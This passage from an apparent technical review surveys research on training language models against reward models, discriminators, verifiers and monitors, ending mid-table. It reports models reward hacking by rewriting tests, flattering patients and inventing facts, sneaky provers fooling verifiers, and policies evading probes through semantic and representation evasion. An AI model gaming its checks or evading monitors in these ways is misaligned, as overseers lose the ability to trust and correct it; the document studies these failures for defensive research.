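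Suppose the starting model uses a trick in one answer out of 1,000, and the reward model wrongly gives the trick 2 points more than an ordinary answer. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy uses the trick 0.7% of the time if β is 1, 5% if β is 0.5, and 96% if β is 0.2. A real improvement that started out equally rare and earned the same score would become just as common, so the penalty limits both equally. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an example. Without a penalty, a model learned to exploit its grader in up to half of its answers. A strong KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but accuracy also stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

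Training a policy against a fixed reward model tends to end in overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the reward model's score almost always keeps rising, while quality as people would judge it improves for a while and then often falls. Measuring that quality with real people is expensive, so researchers often use a large "gold" reward model instead, train much smaller reward models on its preferences, and treat the gold model's score as the true quality.

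### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi used this method to study repeated retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, they used the gold model to label preferences between the newest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They used eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

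In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and it ended up below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even that far out. How much retraining helped depended on three design choices:

| Choice | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything | Keeping everything was clearly best, and sampling was slightly better than using the newest round |
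| Reward model | Newest only; average score of all; lowest score of any; average of their weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the average and lowest scores came close to the benefit of keeping all data |
| Policy's starting point | Original model; latest policy; a point between the two | The original model was best and the latest policy worst |

Keeping all the data probably helped mainly because there was more of it. In the fourth round, a reward model trained on all the data had four times as much as one trained on only the newest round. A reward model trained on the fixed-size sample, which also covered all four rounds, did only slightly better than one trained on the newest data alone.

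Training against a better detector doesn't undo what the policy learned from a worse one, according to the results for different starting points. Policies that continued from the latest version overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Their answers had also become less varied, which left reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to reinforce. Starting from a point between the old and new weights worked better on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Restarting from the original model avoids the problem but also discards any real progress.

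The gains had largely levelled off after three rounds. Some overoptimization remained in every configuration, and four rounds are too few to tell whether it would eventually disappear. All of these models are also very small by current standards.

Wolf and colleagues also ask when such a loop must converge. They call a reward model performatively stable if retraining it on the answers of a policy optimised against it gives the same reward model. A theorem from 2020 guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. This condition generally fails in RLHF. The formula for the best policy implies that changing the gap between two answers' scores by Δ changes the logarithm of their odds by Δ/β. With β = 0.0001, a change of 0.001 would multiply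 the odds by about 22,000. Real training stops long before it reaches the best policy, but the policy can still react strongly to small changes. Even a stable reward model need only be accurate on the answers that its own policy gives.

### What outside labels change

A GAN's discriminator is trained on labels that record where each image came from, so its loss rises as the generator improves. In RLHF, the labels record which answer people prefer, regardless of which model wrote it. The reward model's score can be written as R = R* + e, where R* is what people really prefer and e is the reward model's error. The policy can raise its score by increasing either term. Retraining shrinks e on the answers the policy now gives, but the reward model's target, R*, stays fixed. The policy and the reward model therefore conflict only over e.

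The two-channel game shows why this can stop a cycle. Suppose an outside inspector labels every fault, and the detector can read both channels. After one round the detector has learned that a fault in A is bad, which is still true when the policy moves the fault to B. After the next round it has learned that a fault in B is bad too, so the policy does best by leaving the fault out. The cycle can return if the detector trains only on the newest labels or is too small to learn both.

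The labels do have to be right. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) considers agents that learn a reward model from the reward they observe. If that reward includes a bonus for hacking, a reward model that keeps learning will learn the bonus too. Freezing the reward model avoids this, but worked only where the model had already captured the true reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) takes part of its reward from a rule-based checker so that the policy can't influence that part by exploiting a judge's biases. Human labels can also be wrong. If people can't recognise a fault, they will reward it, and the loop will settle on behaviour that satisfies the labellers. Wolf and colleagues' simulation can't show this because it defines the gold model's preferences as the truth.

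Outside labels also help only with faults that somebody finds. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a language model periodically reads the policy's answers during training and writes penalties for faults that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge applies these penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. The penalties allowed longer training and gave better results, and they still helped after the researchers had retrained the reward model on the faults they had found.

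### Updating the judge at every step

Some recent methods use no preference labels and instead train the policy against a discriminator, much like a GAN. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small "student" models to imitate a "teacher", GPT-5-Chat, using only its written answers. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's, and the student's reward is the score its own answer receives. The teacher's answers are fixed, but the discriminator is trained to give whatever the student writes a lower score, even if it is just as good.

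The student and the discriminator first train on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. Then, for two more passes, each batch of 256 prompts updates each model once. The whole run takes about 2,400 steps. A 14-billion-parameter student improved from 50.0 to 52.1 on a score given by GPT-4o. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers reached 50.6, and the teacher scored 51.7.

Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator against a frozen student, froze the discriminator, and then trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When they instead updated the discriminator throughout training, they saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps. The 14-billion-parameter student's average answer still grew from 322 to 439 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 329.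 The published scores come from the best checkpoint with an acceptable answer length, which may not be the last iterate.

A larger discriminator did not help. Doubling its size from 7 to 14 billion parameters lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 50.5, and a 3-billion-parameter student scored 1.1 points lower with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator than with a smaller one. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the student's score by 1.8 points, to slightly below that of ordinary fine-tuning.

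Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used a discriminator simple enough to show what goes wrong when it is frozen. It sees only eight features of an answer, including its length and ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, and it learns to separate example answers by GPT-5.1 from those of a 3-billion-parameter policy. The first fit gave longer answers a higher score. The policy, which had already been fine-tuned on the examples, then made its answers longer and longer:

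| | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Average length late in training (574 tokens early in the frozen run) | 1,480 tokens | about 648 tokens |
| Chance that an example outscores a policy answer | 8% | about 54% |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Win rate with length removed from the features | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The frozen discriminator almost always scored the policy's answers above the examples they were supposed to imitate. Refitting it on recent answers corrected this. But refitting made almost no difference when Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the discriminator's features, so its benefit came from stopping the policy from exploiting length.

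Updating the judge doesn't always prevent exploitation. In *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026), a model that generates artificial market data was trained against a critic that was also learning. All three 50-step runs improved for 15 to 20 steps, then got worse as the generator began to exploit the critic. Two lost roughly all their gains, and the third ended up worse than the reference model. The critic regained its ability to tell real data from generated data, but only after the generator had deteriorated.

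### Moving targets and old answers

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, work out what the discriminator in Ye and colleagues' method is learning. If τ(y) is the teacher's probability of giving answer y, and q(y) is that answer's share of the student answers used to train the discriminator, the ideal score is

log[τ(y)/q(y)] + a constant.

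The reward for an answer depends on how often the student already gives it. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, A and B, and the teacher gives A 80% of the time while the student gives it 20% of the time. The reward for A is then higher than the reward for B by log 16, or 2.77. If the student overshoots and gives A 95% of the time, the reward for B is higher by 1.56. The rewards are equal when the student gives A 80% of the time, and a student that takes small steps against an up-to-date discriminator should settle there. With full best responses, the student would swing back and forth, as in the two-channel game.

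GAN engineers stabilize this kind of training with gradient penalties, but the usual remedy here is to keep training the discriminator on old answers. Ma and colleagues draw half of each discriminator batch from a pool of answers from roughly the last 16 steps. If the student gave A half the time in those steps, A's lead in the example falls from 2.77 to 2.01, so the student is less likely to overshoot.

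In one run of 748 updates, the pool reduced the number of times the discriminator did worse than chance on fresh answers from six to one. Average scores rose by 1 to 2 percentage points across two students and three judges. The discriminator's average accuracy was about 90% with or without the pool. It would be 50% at the game's equilibrium, where the student matches the teacher, so the students improved without coming close to equilibrium.

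Cai and colleagues found that their method depended on old answers. It trains one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons and then answers a question, and the critic sees that answer next to an expert's and must pick out the expert's or declare a tie. Each batch updates both roles at once. In the mathematics experiments, the critic earns 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The policy earns 1 for fooling the critic and 0.6 for a tie. Both roles therefore earn more from a tie than they would on average from a coin flip, which favors settling on ties once the answers are equally good.

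Half of the critic's examples come from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without this store, the critic's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually rated everything a tie. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the store scored 35.4% on mathematics problems, compared with 41.3% for the full method. Cai and colleagues conclude that the policy was cycling through old tricks that the critic no longer detected. This is plausible, but an oscillating reward is only indirect evidence of cycling, and a cross-play table would test for it directly.

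With the store in place, training was stable on mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5%, while the best alternative without an answer checker reached 49.3% and training with a checker reached 66.2%. On poetry, both sides' rewards kept oscillating, although quality rose overall and the policy's poems beat the expert's 25% of the time, up from 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The difference in stability may come from the labels. A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so comparing the policy's answer with the expert's is close to checking it against an outside label. The same comparison is less informative for poetry, because two good poems can have almost nothing in common. Cai and colleagues leave open whether the oscillation reflects several equally valid styles or a harmful instability.

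### Adding a discriminator to a flawed checker

A discriminator can also make up for a weakness in an outside check. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to return a solution file and an unchanged test file. The checker ran the returned test, so the model could pass by rewriting it. They multiplied the checker's result (0 or 1) by the discriminator's estimated probability that the answer came from a set of demonstrations, about 10% of which also involved cheating.

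Cheating rose around step 30 and then fell to almost nothing, probably because it had become far more common in the policy's answers than in the demonstrations. If 90% of the policy's passing answers cheat, an ideal discriminator that looks only at cheating gives a cheating answer a score of 0.1 and an honest one 0.9. By this argument, cheating should fall towards its share of the demonstrations, so the final rate of 1% was lower than expected. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

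With the checker and a KL penalty but no discriminator, the cheating rate stayed above 96% at every penalty strength tried. This may be because the penalty for cheating is so small compared with the reward for passing the test. If the starting model cheats 10% of the time, as the demonstrations do, the KL divergence between it and a policy that always cheats can be as little as log 10, or 2.3 nats. At the strongest setting, β = 0.01, that gives a penalty of 0.023, compared with a reward of 1 for passing the test.

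The method was less stable when Damani and colleagues used it to train a model to write stories. A discriminator given the full text relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead made training steadier and raised the reward. But the discriminator can't detect faults that the descriptions leave out, so the policy's stories could still contain them.

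## Provers and verifiers trained in rounds

A policy can also learn to make its answers easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, the policy (the prover) gives an answer with a supporting argument, and a weaker detector (the verifier) decides whether to accept it. Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced this game for neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) and found that the outcome depends on which side commits first.

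### Completeness and soundness

In their version, every input x has a correct answer f(x), 1 for yes and 0 for no. The prover sees x and sends a message p(x). The verifier v sees both and gives a probability that the answer is yes. The verifier's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The prover's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the verifier gave to yes, whatever the correct answer is. The two losses are therefore identical when the correct answer is yes and opposed when it is no.

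A good verifier has two properties:

- Completeness: there is a prover p such that v(x, p(x)) = f(x) for every x. With the right help, the verifier accepts everything it should.
- Soundness: for every prover p and every x, if v(x, p(x)) = 1, then f(x) = 1. No message can make the verifier accept when the answer is no.

One experiment used small images that each contained a red or a blue plus sign. The prover always argued for blue. The verifier could look at only part of the image, and the prover sent it a location to look at. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected that patch.

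### Why the verifier should commit first

Suppose x is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the verifier can't see it. The prover can send either the true value of x or a blank message. A small smoothing term in the verifier's training keeps its probabilities between 1/12 and 11/12.

If the prover commits first to always sending a blank, the verifier can only answer ½, and the prover's loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the prover instead commits to sending 1 whenever x = 1, the verifier learns that a blank means 0. The prover's loss is then 0.09 when x = 1 and 2.48 when x = 0, which averages 1.29. A prover that commits first therefore gets a lower loss by sending no information. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone" and prove that gradient descent leads to it when the prover takes the verifier's reply into account.

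A prover that treats the verifier's current rule as fixed instead learns to send 1 when x = 1. If the verifier accepts half of all blanks, doing so cuts the prover's loss from 0.69 to 0.09. A larger share of the remaining blanks then comes from x = 0, so the verifier accepts fewer of them, which gives the prover even more reason to send 1 when it can. Eventually the verifier accepts only the message 1. Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to this protocol if the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

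They also compare the possible orders of commitment in general:

| Who commits first | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Yes | Yes | None, under the theorem's assumptions |
| Both at once | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover, which then gains nothing from a useful message |
| Prover | No | No | The prover withholds information |

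The verifier must choose its strategy before it sees the input. Otherwise its best strategy is a rule that always gives the correct answer to that input, and it learns nothing about checking.

In the verifier-first game, the prover's best response to a complete and sound verifier is to send valid proofs when they exist, and it can't gain anything when they don't. The verifier's loss is therefore zero. A verifier that lacks either property has a positive loss on some input, so a leader that anticipates the prover's response would not choose it. This proof assumes that a complete and sound verifier is among the available choices.

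Ordinary alternation doesn't make the verifier a leader. Anil and colleagues trained with alternating gradient steps, then froze the verifier and tested it in two ways, by training the prover further against it and by optimising the messages directly. In the image task, the verifier's precision, the share of its acceptances that were correct, was 1.00 in the first test and 0.99 in the second. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover scored 0 in both. However, the good results come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training.

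The theorem also assumes a deterministic prover and a verifier that mixes deterministic rules. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) relaxes these restrictions, allows small probabilities of error, and proves that a verifier-first equilibrium is then neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid protocol. One difficulty is that training minimises the average loss, whereas soundness concerns every input. A verifier that a prover can always fool on one input in a million has almost no average loss, but it isn't sound.

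It is not always best for the verifier to lead. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses a different game, in which the prover faces an opponent that estimates the probability that the prover's claims are true. The prover leads in this game because the paper's proof constructs the opponent's strategy in response to a fixed prover.

### One round of the OpenAI experiment

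Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried the game on language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became mostly unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones.

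The prover and the verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier had used only about a thousandth as much computation in pretraining. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to a standard dataset and gave each side a separate half for training. One round went as follows:

1. They collected solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
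2. They trained a verifier, starting from its original weights, to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem.
3. They froze the verifier and trained a prover against it, again from the original weights. For each problem, a random draw told the prover to be either helpful or sneaky.

The prover was meant to write a solution that the verifier would accept, which had to be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The researchers subtracted the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score to get V′. If V′ was positive, the reward was V′ for a solution whose correctness matched the role and −V′ for one whose correctness did not. Otherwise, the reward was −1.

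Only the stored solutions carried over to the next round. The verifier therefore kept training on old exploits, like a reward model trained on preference data from every round. This makes the verifier's side of the loop somewhat like fictitious play, but the prover trained only against the latest verifier.

The results were different with an alternative reward, which gave the prover the verifier's score when the solution fitted the role and a fixed penalty otherwise. With this reward, the sneaky role needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1. Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style without checking the mathematics. A very small classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout training with the alternative reward. With the main reward, it could do so almost perfectly by the end of the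 first round but was close to chance in the last.

### A theorem about unlimited provers

Kirchner and colleagues define the two properties slightly differently. Let h be the helpful prover and s a sneaky one, and let correct(x, z) be 1 if solution z has the right answer to problem x and 0 otherwise.

- Completeness: correct(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every x.
- Soundness: if correct(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0, for every x and every s in the same model class as h.

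Completeness now also requires the prover to solve every problem. They prove that a verifier and a helpful prover have both properties if and only if the two form a verifier-first Stackelberg equilibrium with some sneaky prover.

To see why soundness follows, suppose the verifier gives a positive score to some incorrect solution. The sneaky prover's best response would include that solution or a more convincing one, so the verifier would have a positive loss. A verifier that commits first would therefore choose a rule that gives no incorrect solution a positive score.

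This argument works only if the sneaky prover can produce any solution to any problem, so the theorem assumes that the model class contains every deterministic function from problems to solutions. Real language models are probabilistic and can represent only some of these functions, and training finds fewer still. A verifier could therefore be stable against every prover that training finds and still accept incorrect solutions that none of those provers produces. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and say they have no guarantee of finding an equilibrium efficiently. The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss, which may be impossible for a model a thousand times smaller than the prover.

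### Results over the rounds

At first, the sneaky prover easily convinced the verifier with incorrect solutions. OpenAI reports that the same exploit no longer worked in the next round, so the prover had to find a new one. The sneaky role also took longer to succeed in later rounds. This could have been a side effect of using the same weights for both roles, so Kirchner and colleagues attacked each verifier with separate provers that had only the sneaky role, using three different rewards and up to 8,000 training steps.

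| Size of verifier relative to prover | Result of the separate attacks |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three kinds of attack kept finding exploits until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded after round 0 |

The surviving errors became subtler. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. In later rounds, most parts of a solution were sound, but GPT-4 could usually still find a serious flaw in at least one.

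The helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds but fell towards the end of each one, perhaps also because of the shared weights. To measure legibility, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions within 45 seconds each, and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors were faster and more accurate on solutions from later helpful provers. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as those from the original prover.

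Human accuracy on the sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, which suggests errors that fool a small verifier also fool people. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a pilot with only ten contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

In another comparison, the prover was not assigned a role and received only the verifier's score, as in ordinary training against a reward model. Retraining the verifier generally delayed overoptimization in later rounds, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This comparison also used the flawed pilot, so it can't establish that the two roles are necessary for legibility.

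The gain in legibility came with a loss of accuracy, which Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. OpenAI says the method achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of 60% for the method and 80% for training for correctness alone. If both accounts are right, the prover started at around 40%.

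### How large the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size while keeping the prover the same. Training followed much the same pattern when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's pretraining compute. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers that wrote nearly meaningless solutions. The verifier was probably too limited to check the mathematics at all.

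A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and the provers trained against it were accurate but hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but they suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. Each time retraining fixed one error, the prover could then find another that the verifier would miss. Separately, training may put less pressure on the prover to write clearly because a large verifier can follow arguments that people find confusing, or work out some answers without help.

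Other work suggests that equal size doesn't always prevent improvement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained a "sneaky generator" and a critic from the same 7-billion-parameter model. The generator turned a correct step of a solution into an incorrect one, and the critic had to detect the error. The generator earned 1 for fooling the critic and −1 for failing, and the critic's rewards were the reverse. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, which tests the ability to find errors in mathematical reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%.

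That test measures how well the critic finds errors in existing solutions, and the critic could improve at this without getting better at withstanding a new opponent trained to fool it. The generator was the weaker player at first, and its disadvantage grew after one round. Chen and colleagues therefore matched the first-round generator against the original critic to create the second round's training data. They found that more balanced opponents helped the critic keep improving.

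### Separating the answer from the explanation

In the ordinary game, one model must both find the answer and explain it clearly. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could do the explaining, and Kim and Lee tested this idea. They trained a solver only for correct answers and then froze it. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it.

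The translator also had two roles. In the faithful role, it had to keep the solver's answer, and in the sneaky role, it had to argue for an incorrect one. Kim and Lee prove that a verifier-first equilibrium of this game gives a faithful translator and a complete and sound verifier. Completeness here requires the verifier to accept the translator's correct solutions, but doesn't require the solver to always be right.

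They used a 7-billion-parameter model for the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost all the tax disappeared. But the ordinary game may have done unusually badly here. Kim and Lee note that its prover had no chance to reason before writing the proof, which could also have lowered its accuracy.

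The experiments did not test legibility on people, and one example shows why such a test is needed. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculated 3 × 42 = 126 and then gave the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same steps and answered 126. The faithful solution had become shorter, but it left out the step a reader would need to tell the two apart.

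### Training both sides without a sneaky role

*RL Tango* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of similar size in alternation, with one verifier update for every three generator updates. The generator received a reward for a correct final answer and smaller rewards for each step the verifier approved. The verifier received a reward when its overall verdict matched the known answer. After 200 generator steps, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% when training used only the known answers.

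Most early solutions were incorrect, so the verifier quickly learned to reject everything. The researchers prevented this by giving more weight to whichever kind of solution, correct or incorrect, was rarer. They also tested smaller models on a simple letter puzzle, freezing one side while the other kept training. The verifier soon stopped improving when the generator was frozen. A generator trained against a frozen verifier made no progress for 20 steps and ended up less accurate than one trained without a verifier.

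*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains one model to solve problems and judge solutions, again using reference answers to label the judgements. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) keeps the helpful and sneaky roles but gives them to two models that search for evidence, while a third model decides whether to accept it. In its simplified theoretical model, the helpful searcher picks the easiest evidence sufficient for an answer, and the sneaky one picks the hardest.

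Known answers are less useful for mathematical proofs, where a correct conclusion can follow from faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started with a verifier trained on experts' scores for proofs. The verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score while inventing faults, so they trained another checker to judge whether the reported faults were real. This raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by that checker, from 0.85 to 0.96.

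They then trained a proof generator against the verifier and used the generator's new proofs to improve the verifier. To label a proof, they ran the verifier many times and checked each reported fault. In the last two iterations, this process replaced human labels entirely. Human experts judged that the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

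The generator and verifier were the same size, and the generator started from the verifier's weights. The labelling process's advantage came from making many attempts to find a fault. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts. But if every attempt misses the same fault, the process labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

### When the experimenters stopped

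In the OpenAI experiment, old exploits stopped working and new attackers generally needed longer to succeed, so the loop did more than cycle. But it ran for only a few rounds, and its stopping rules make it difficult to tell whether it had converged. In the main run, each round ended once the sneaky role's incorrect solutions scored as high as the helpful role's correct ones. OpenAI says training ended altogether when the sneaky role could no longer convince the verifier. There may have been no convincing incorrect solutions left, or the prover may only have needed more training to find one, as the original attacker did in the Go experiments.

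Kim and Lee stopped their version of the ordinary game in round 4, when the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one in eight passes through the data. They ran eight rounds of the decoupled game, while Chen and colleagues ran only two of theirs. *RL Tango* reduced the weight on the verifier's step-by-step rewards from 0.1 to 0.001 during the main runs to lower the risk of reward hacking. Its good final results are therefore weak evidence about whether the generator would eventually have exploited the verifier if the weight had stayed at 0.1.

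Kirchner and colleagues chose the mix of old and new solutions partly by checking whether robustness increased from round to round. They tuned this mix for one verifier size and reused it for the others. The increases at other sizes and under separate attacks are therefore better evidence than the increase in the run they tuned.

The task also suited the method. School mathematics problems are fairly easy and have standard solutions, and the researchers knew every answer, so in each round they could give the verifier almost error-free labels for the prover's latest solutions. Kirchner and colleagues say the method would be less useful where correct answers are too difficult or expensive to collect, and they leave training with few or no such answers to future work.

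## Penalising a language model when a monitor fires

In the prover-verifier experiments, the researchers knew every correct answer. Developers more often have a reward that is roughly right but has a loophole. A simple safeguard is to run a monitor on every answer during training and subtract a penalty whenever it fires. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests how well this works.

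Most of their monitors stayed fixed throughout training, so the experiments cover only the half of the alternation in which the policy adapts. One of the probes was trained on data from earlier runs, which amounts to a single detector update.

### Three tasks with loopholes

The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. Wong and colleagues trained it on three tasks, with ten random seeds for each setting. They did not prompt or fine-tune it to exploit the loopholes, so it had to find them during training.

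| Task | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Solving programming problems | 3 for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for code that compiles | An answer can replace the tests with its own |
| Answering patients' questions | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Agree with whatever the patient suggests |
| Writing short biographies | Points for the number of facts (counted double), the share that are true, and the quality of the writing | Invent facts |

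For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers. Training made each answer more or less likely according to how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the average of the 16. The policy answered without writing any reasoning, so the monitors could use only its answers or its internal activations.

The monitors were probes and judges. The probes were small classifiers that read the policy's activations, and most were trained on unrelated examples of deception, flattery or false statements. The judges were larger language models that rated the answer from 0 to 10 for reward hacking. Their instructions described reward hacking in general but not the specific loophole.

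Without a monitor, all ten programming runs ended in reward hacking, meaning more answers exploited the loophole than solved the problem. Most runs still ended in reward hacking when a probe or a judge penalised the policy. The policy ended up solving about as many problems as before training, and far fewer than a policy trained without the loophole.

### Random errors and errors with a pattern

To find out how much a monitor's accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some of them at random. They compared the average rewards of hacking and of honest attempts under a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time. The same calculation works for any monitor. Let r be the share of hacks it catches, f the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags, and s the share of honest attempts that solve the problem. If the penalty is 3, hacking always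 works and all the code compiles, the average rewards are

hacking: 3.5 − 3r
honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3f.

An honest attempt therefore earns more reward on average when r − f > 1 − s. The policy solved about 35% of problems by the time hacking began, so r − f had to be above 0.65.

| Monitor | Accuracy before training | Hacks caught, r | Honest attempts flagged, f | r − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
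| Simulated, 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Simulated, 70% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Judge | 86% | 67% | 4% | 0.64 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 10% | 0.41 |

So even before the policy adapted to them, the probe caught too few hacks to make honesty the better-rewarded choice, and the judge fell just short of the rate needed. These figures don't fully explain the results, because they imply that the judge should have suppressed hacking much better than the 70% simulated monitor, yet the simulated monitor did at least as well as both real ones.

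Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to the pattern of the monitors' errors. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of hacks. The first misses at random, so every hack earns 0.8 on average, however the policy writes it. The second misses only one kind of hack, which initially makes up a tenth of the total. That kind earns 3.5 every time, so training shifts the policy towards it and the catch rate falls from 90% towards zero. A detector that always reads the same channel in the two-channel game fails in the same way.

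The simulated monitors need the true labels, so nobody could use them in practice. But they show that testing a monitor's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to what happens during training.

The inequality also suggests that easier problems should reduce hacking, since a higher solve rate raises the expected reward for honest attempts. Wong and colleagues tested this on two easier problem sets. On the easiest, where the untrained model solved 49% of problems instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and those runs took about 70 steps longer to do so. Doubling the length of training barely changed the results, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

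Those runs had no penalty, so a hack still earned more reward than an honest attempt. The way training compares answers may explain the result. If a hack is the only success among 16 answers, its reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If half of the answers succeed, the reward for each success, whether a hack or a correct answer, is only 1 standard deviation above the average.

### Existing errors first, changed representations later

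A policy can escape a probe in two ways. It can write hacks that the probe would have missed from the start, which Wong and colleagues call semantic evasion. Or its activations can change so that the probe gives the same text a lower score, which they call representation evasion. To separate the two, they fed each answer to both the trained model and the original one and measured

drift = probe's score on the trained model's activations − probe's score on the original model's activations.

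The text is identical in both cases, so a negative drift has to come from a change inside the model.

In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came first, and the representations shifted only after hacking had become common. Someone who examined only the final model would find both and could easily conclude that the shift had made the hacking possible.

Other researchers have trained models chiefly to evade monitors and found that they can learn to do so. Wong and colleagues trained a policy on an ordinary task, and the probe affected it only through a penalty subtracted from its reward, whereas in gradient reversal the encoder receives gradients directly from its adversary. Contrary to earlier work, they found that the penalty was enough to shift the representations.

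The drift was mostly local. It was large at layer 22 of the model's 36 layers, where the probe read, and smaller at layer 18. Probes trained on the same data showed no drift at layer 9 and a slightly positive drift at layers 27 and 35. This looks more like concealment from one detector than removal, as when fresh classifiers recovered an attribute that an adversary could no longer detect. Wong and colleagues did not test this directly by training a new probe on the changed layer.

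### One turn of retraining

Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on the programming task itself. They had the final policies from three unmonitored runs each answer 704 new problems five times, then trained the probe to tell hacks from other answers. It caught about 92% of hacks and flagged roughly 6% of other answers, which comfortably satisfies the inequality above. They then trained the original model again with this probe as a fixed penalty.

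| Probe | Runs | Average drift | 95% confidence interval |
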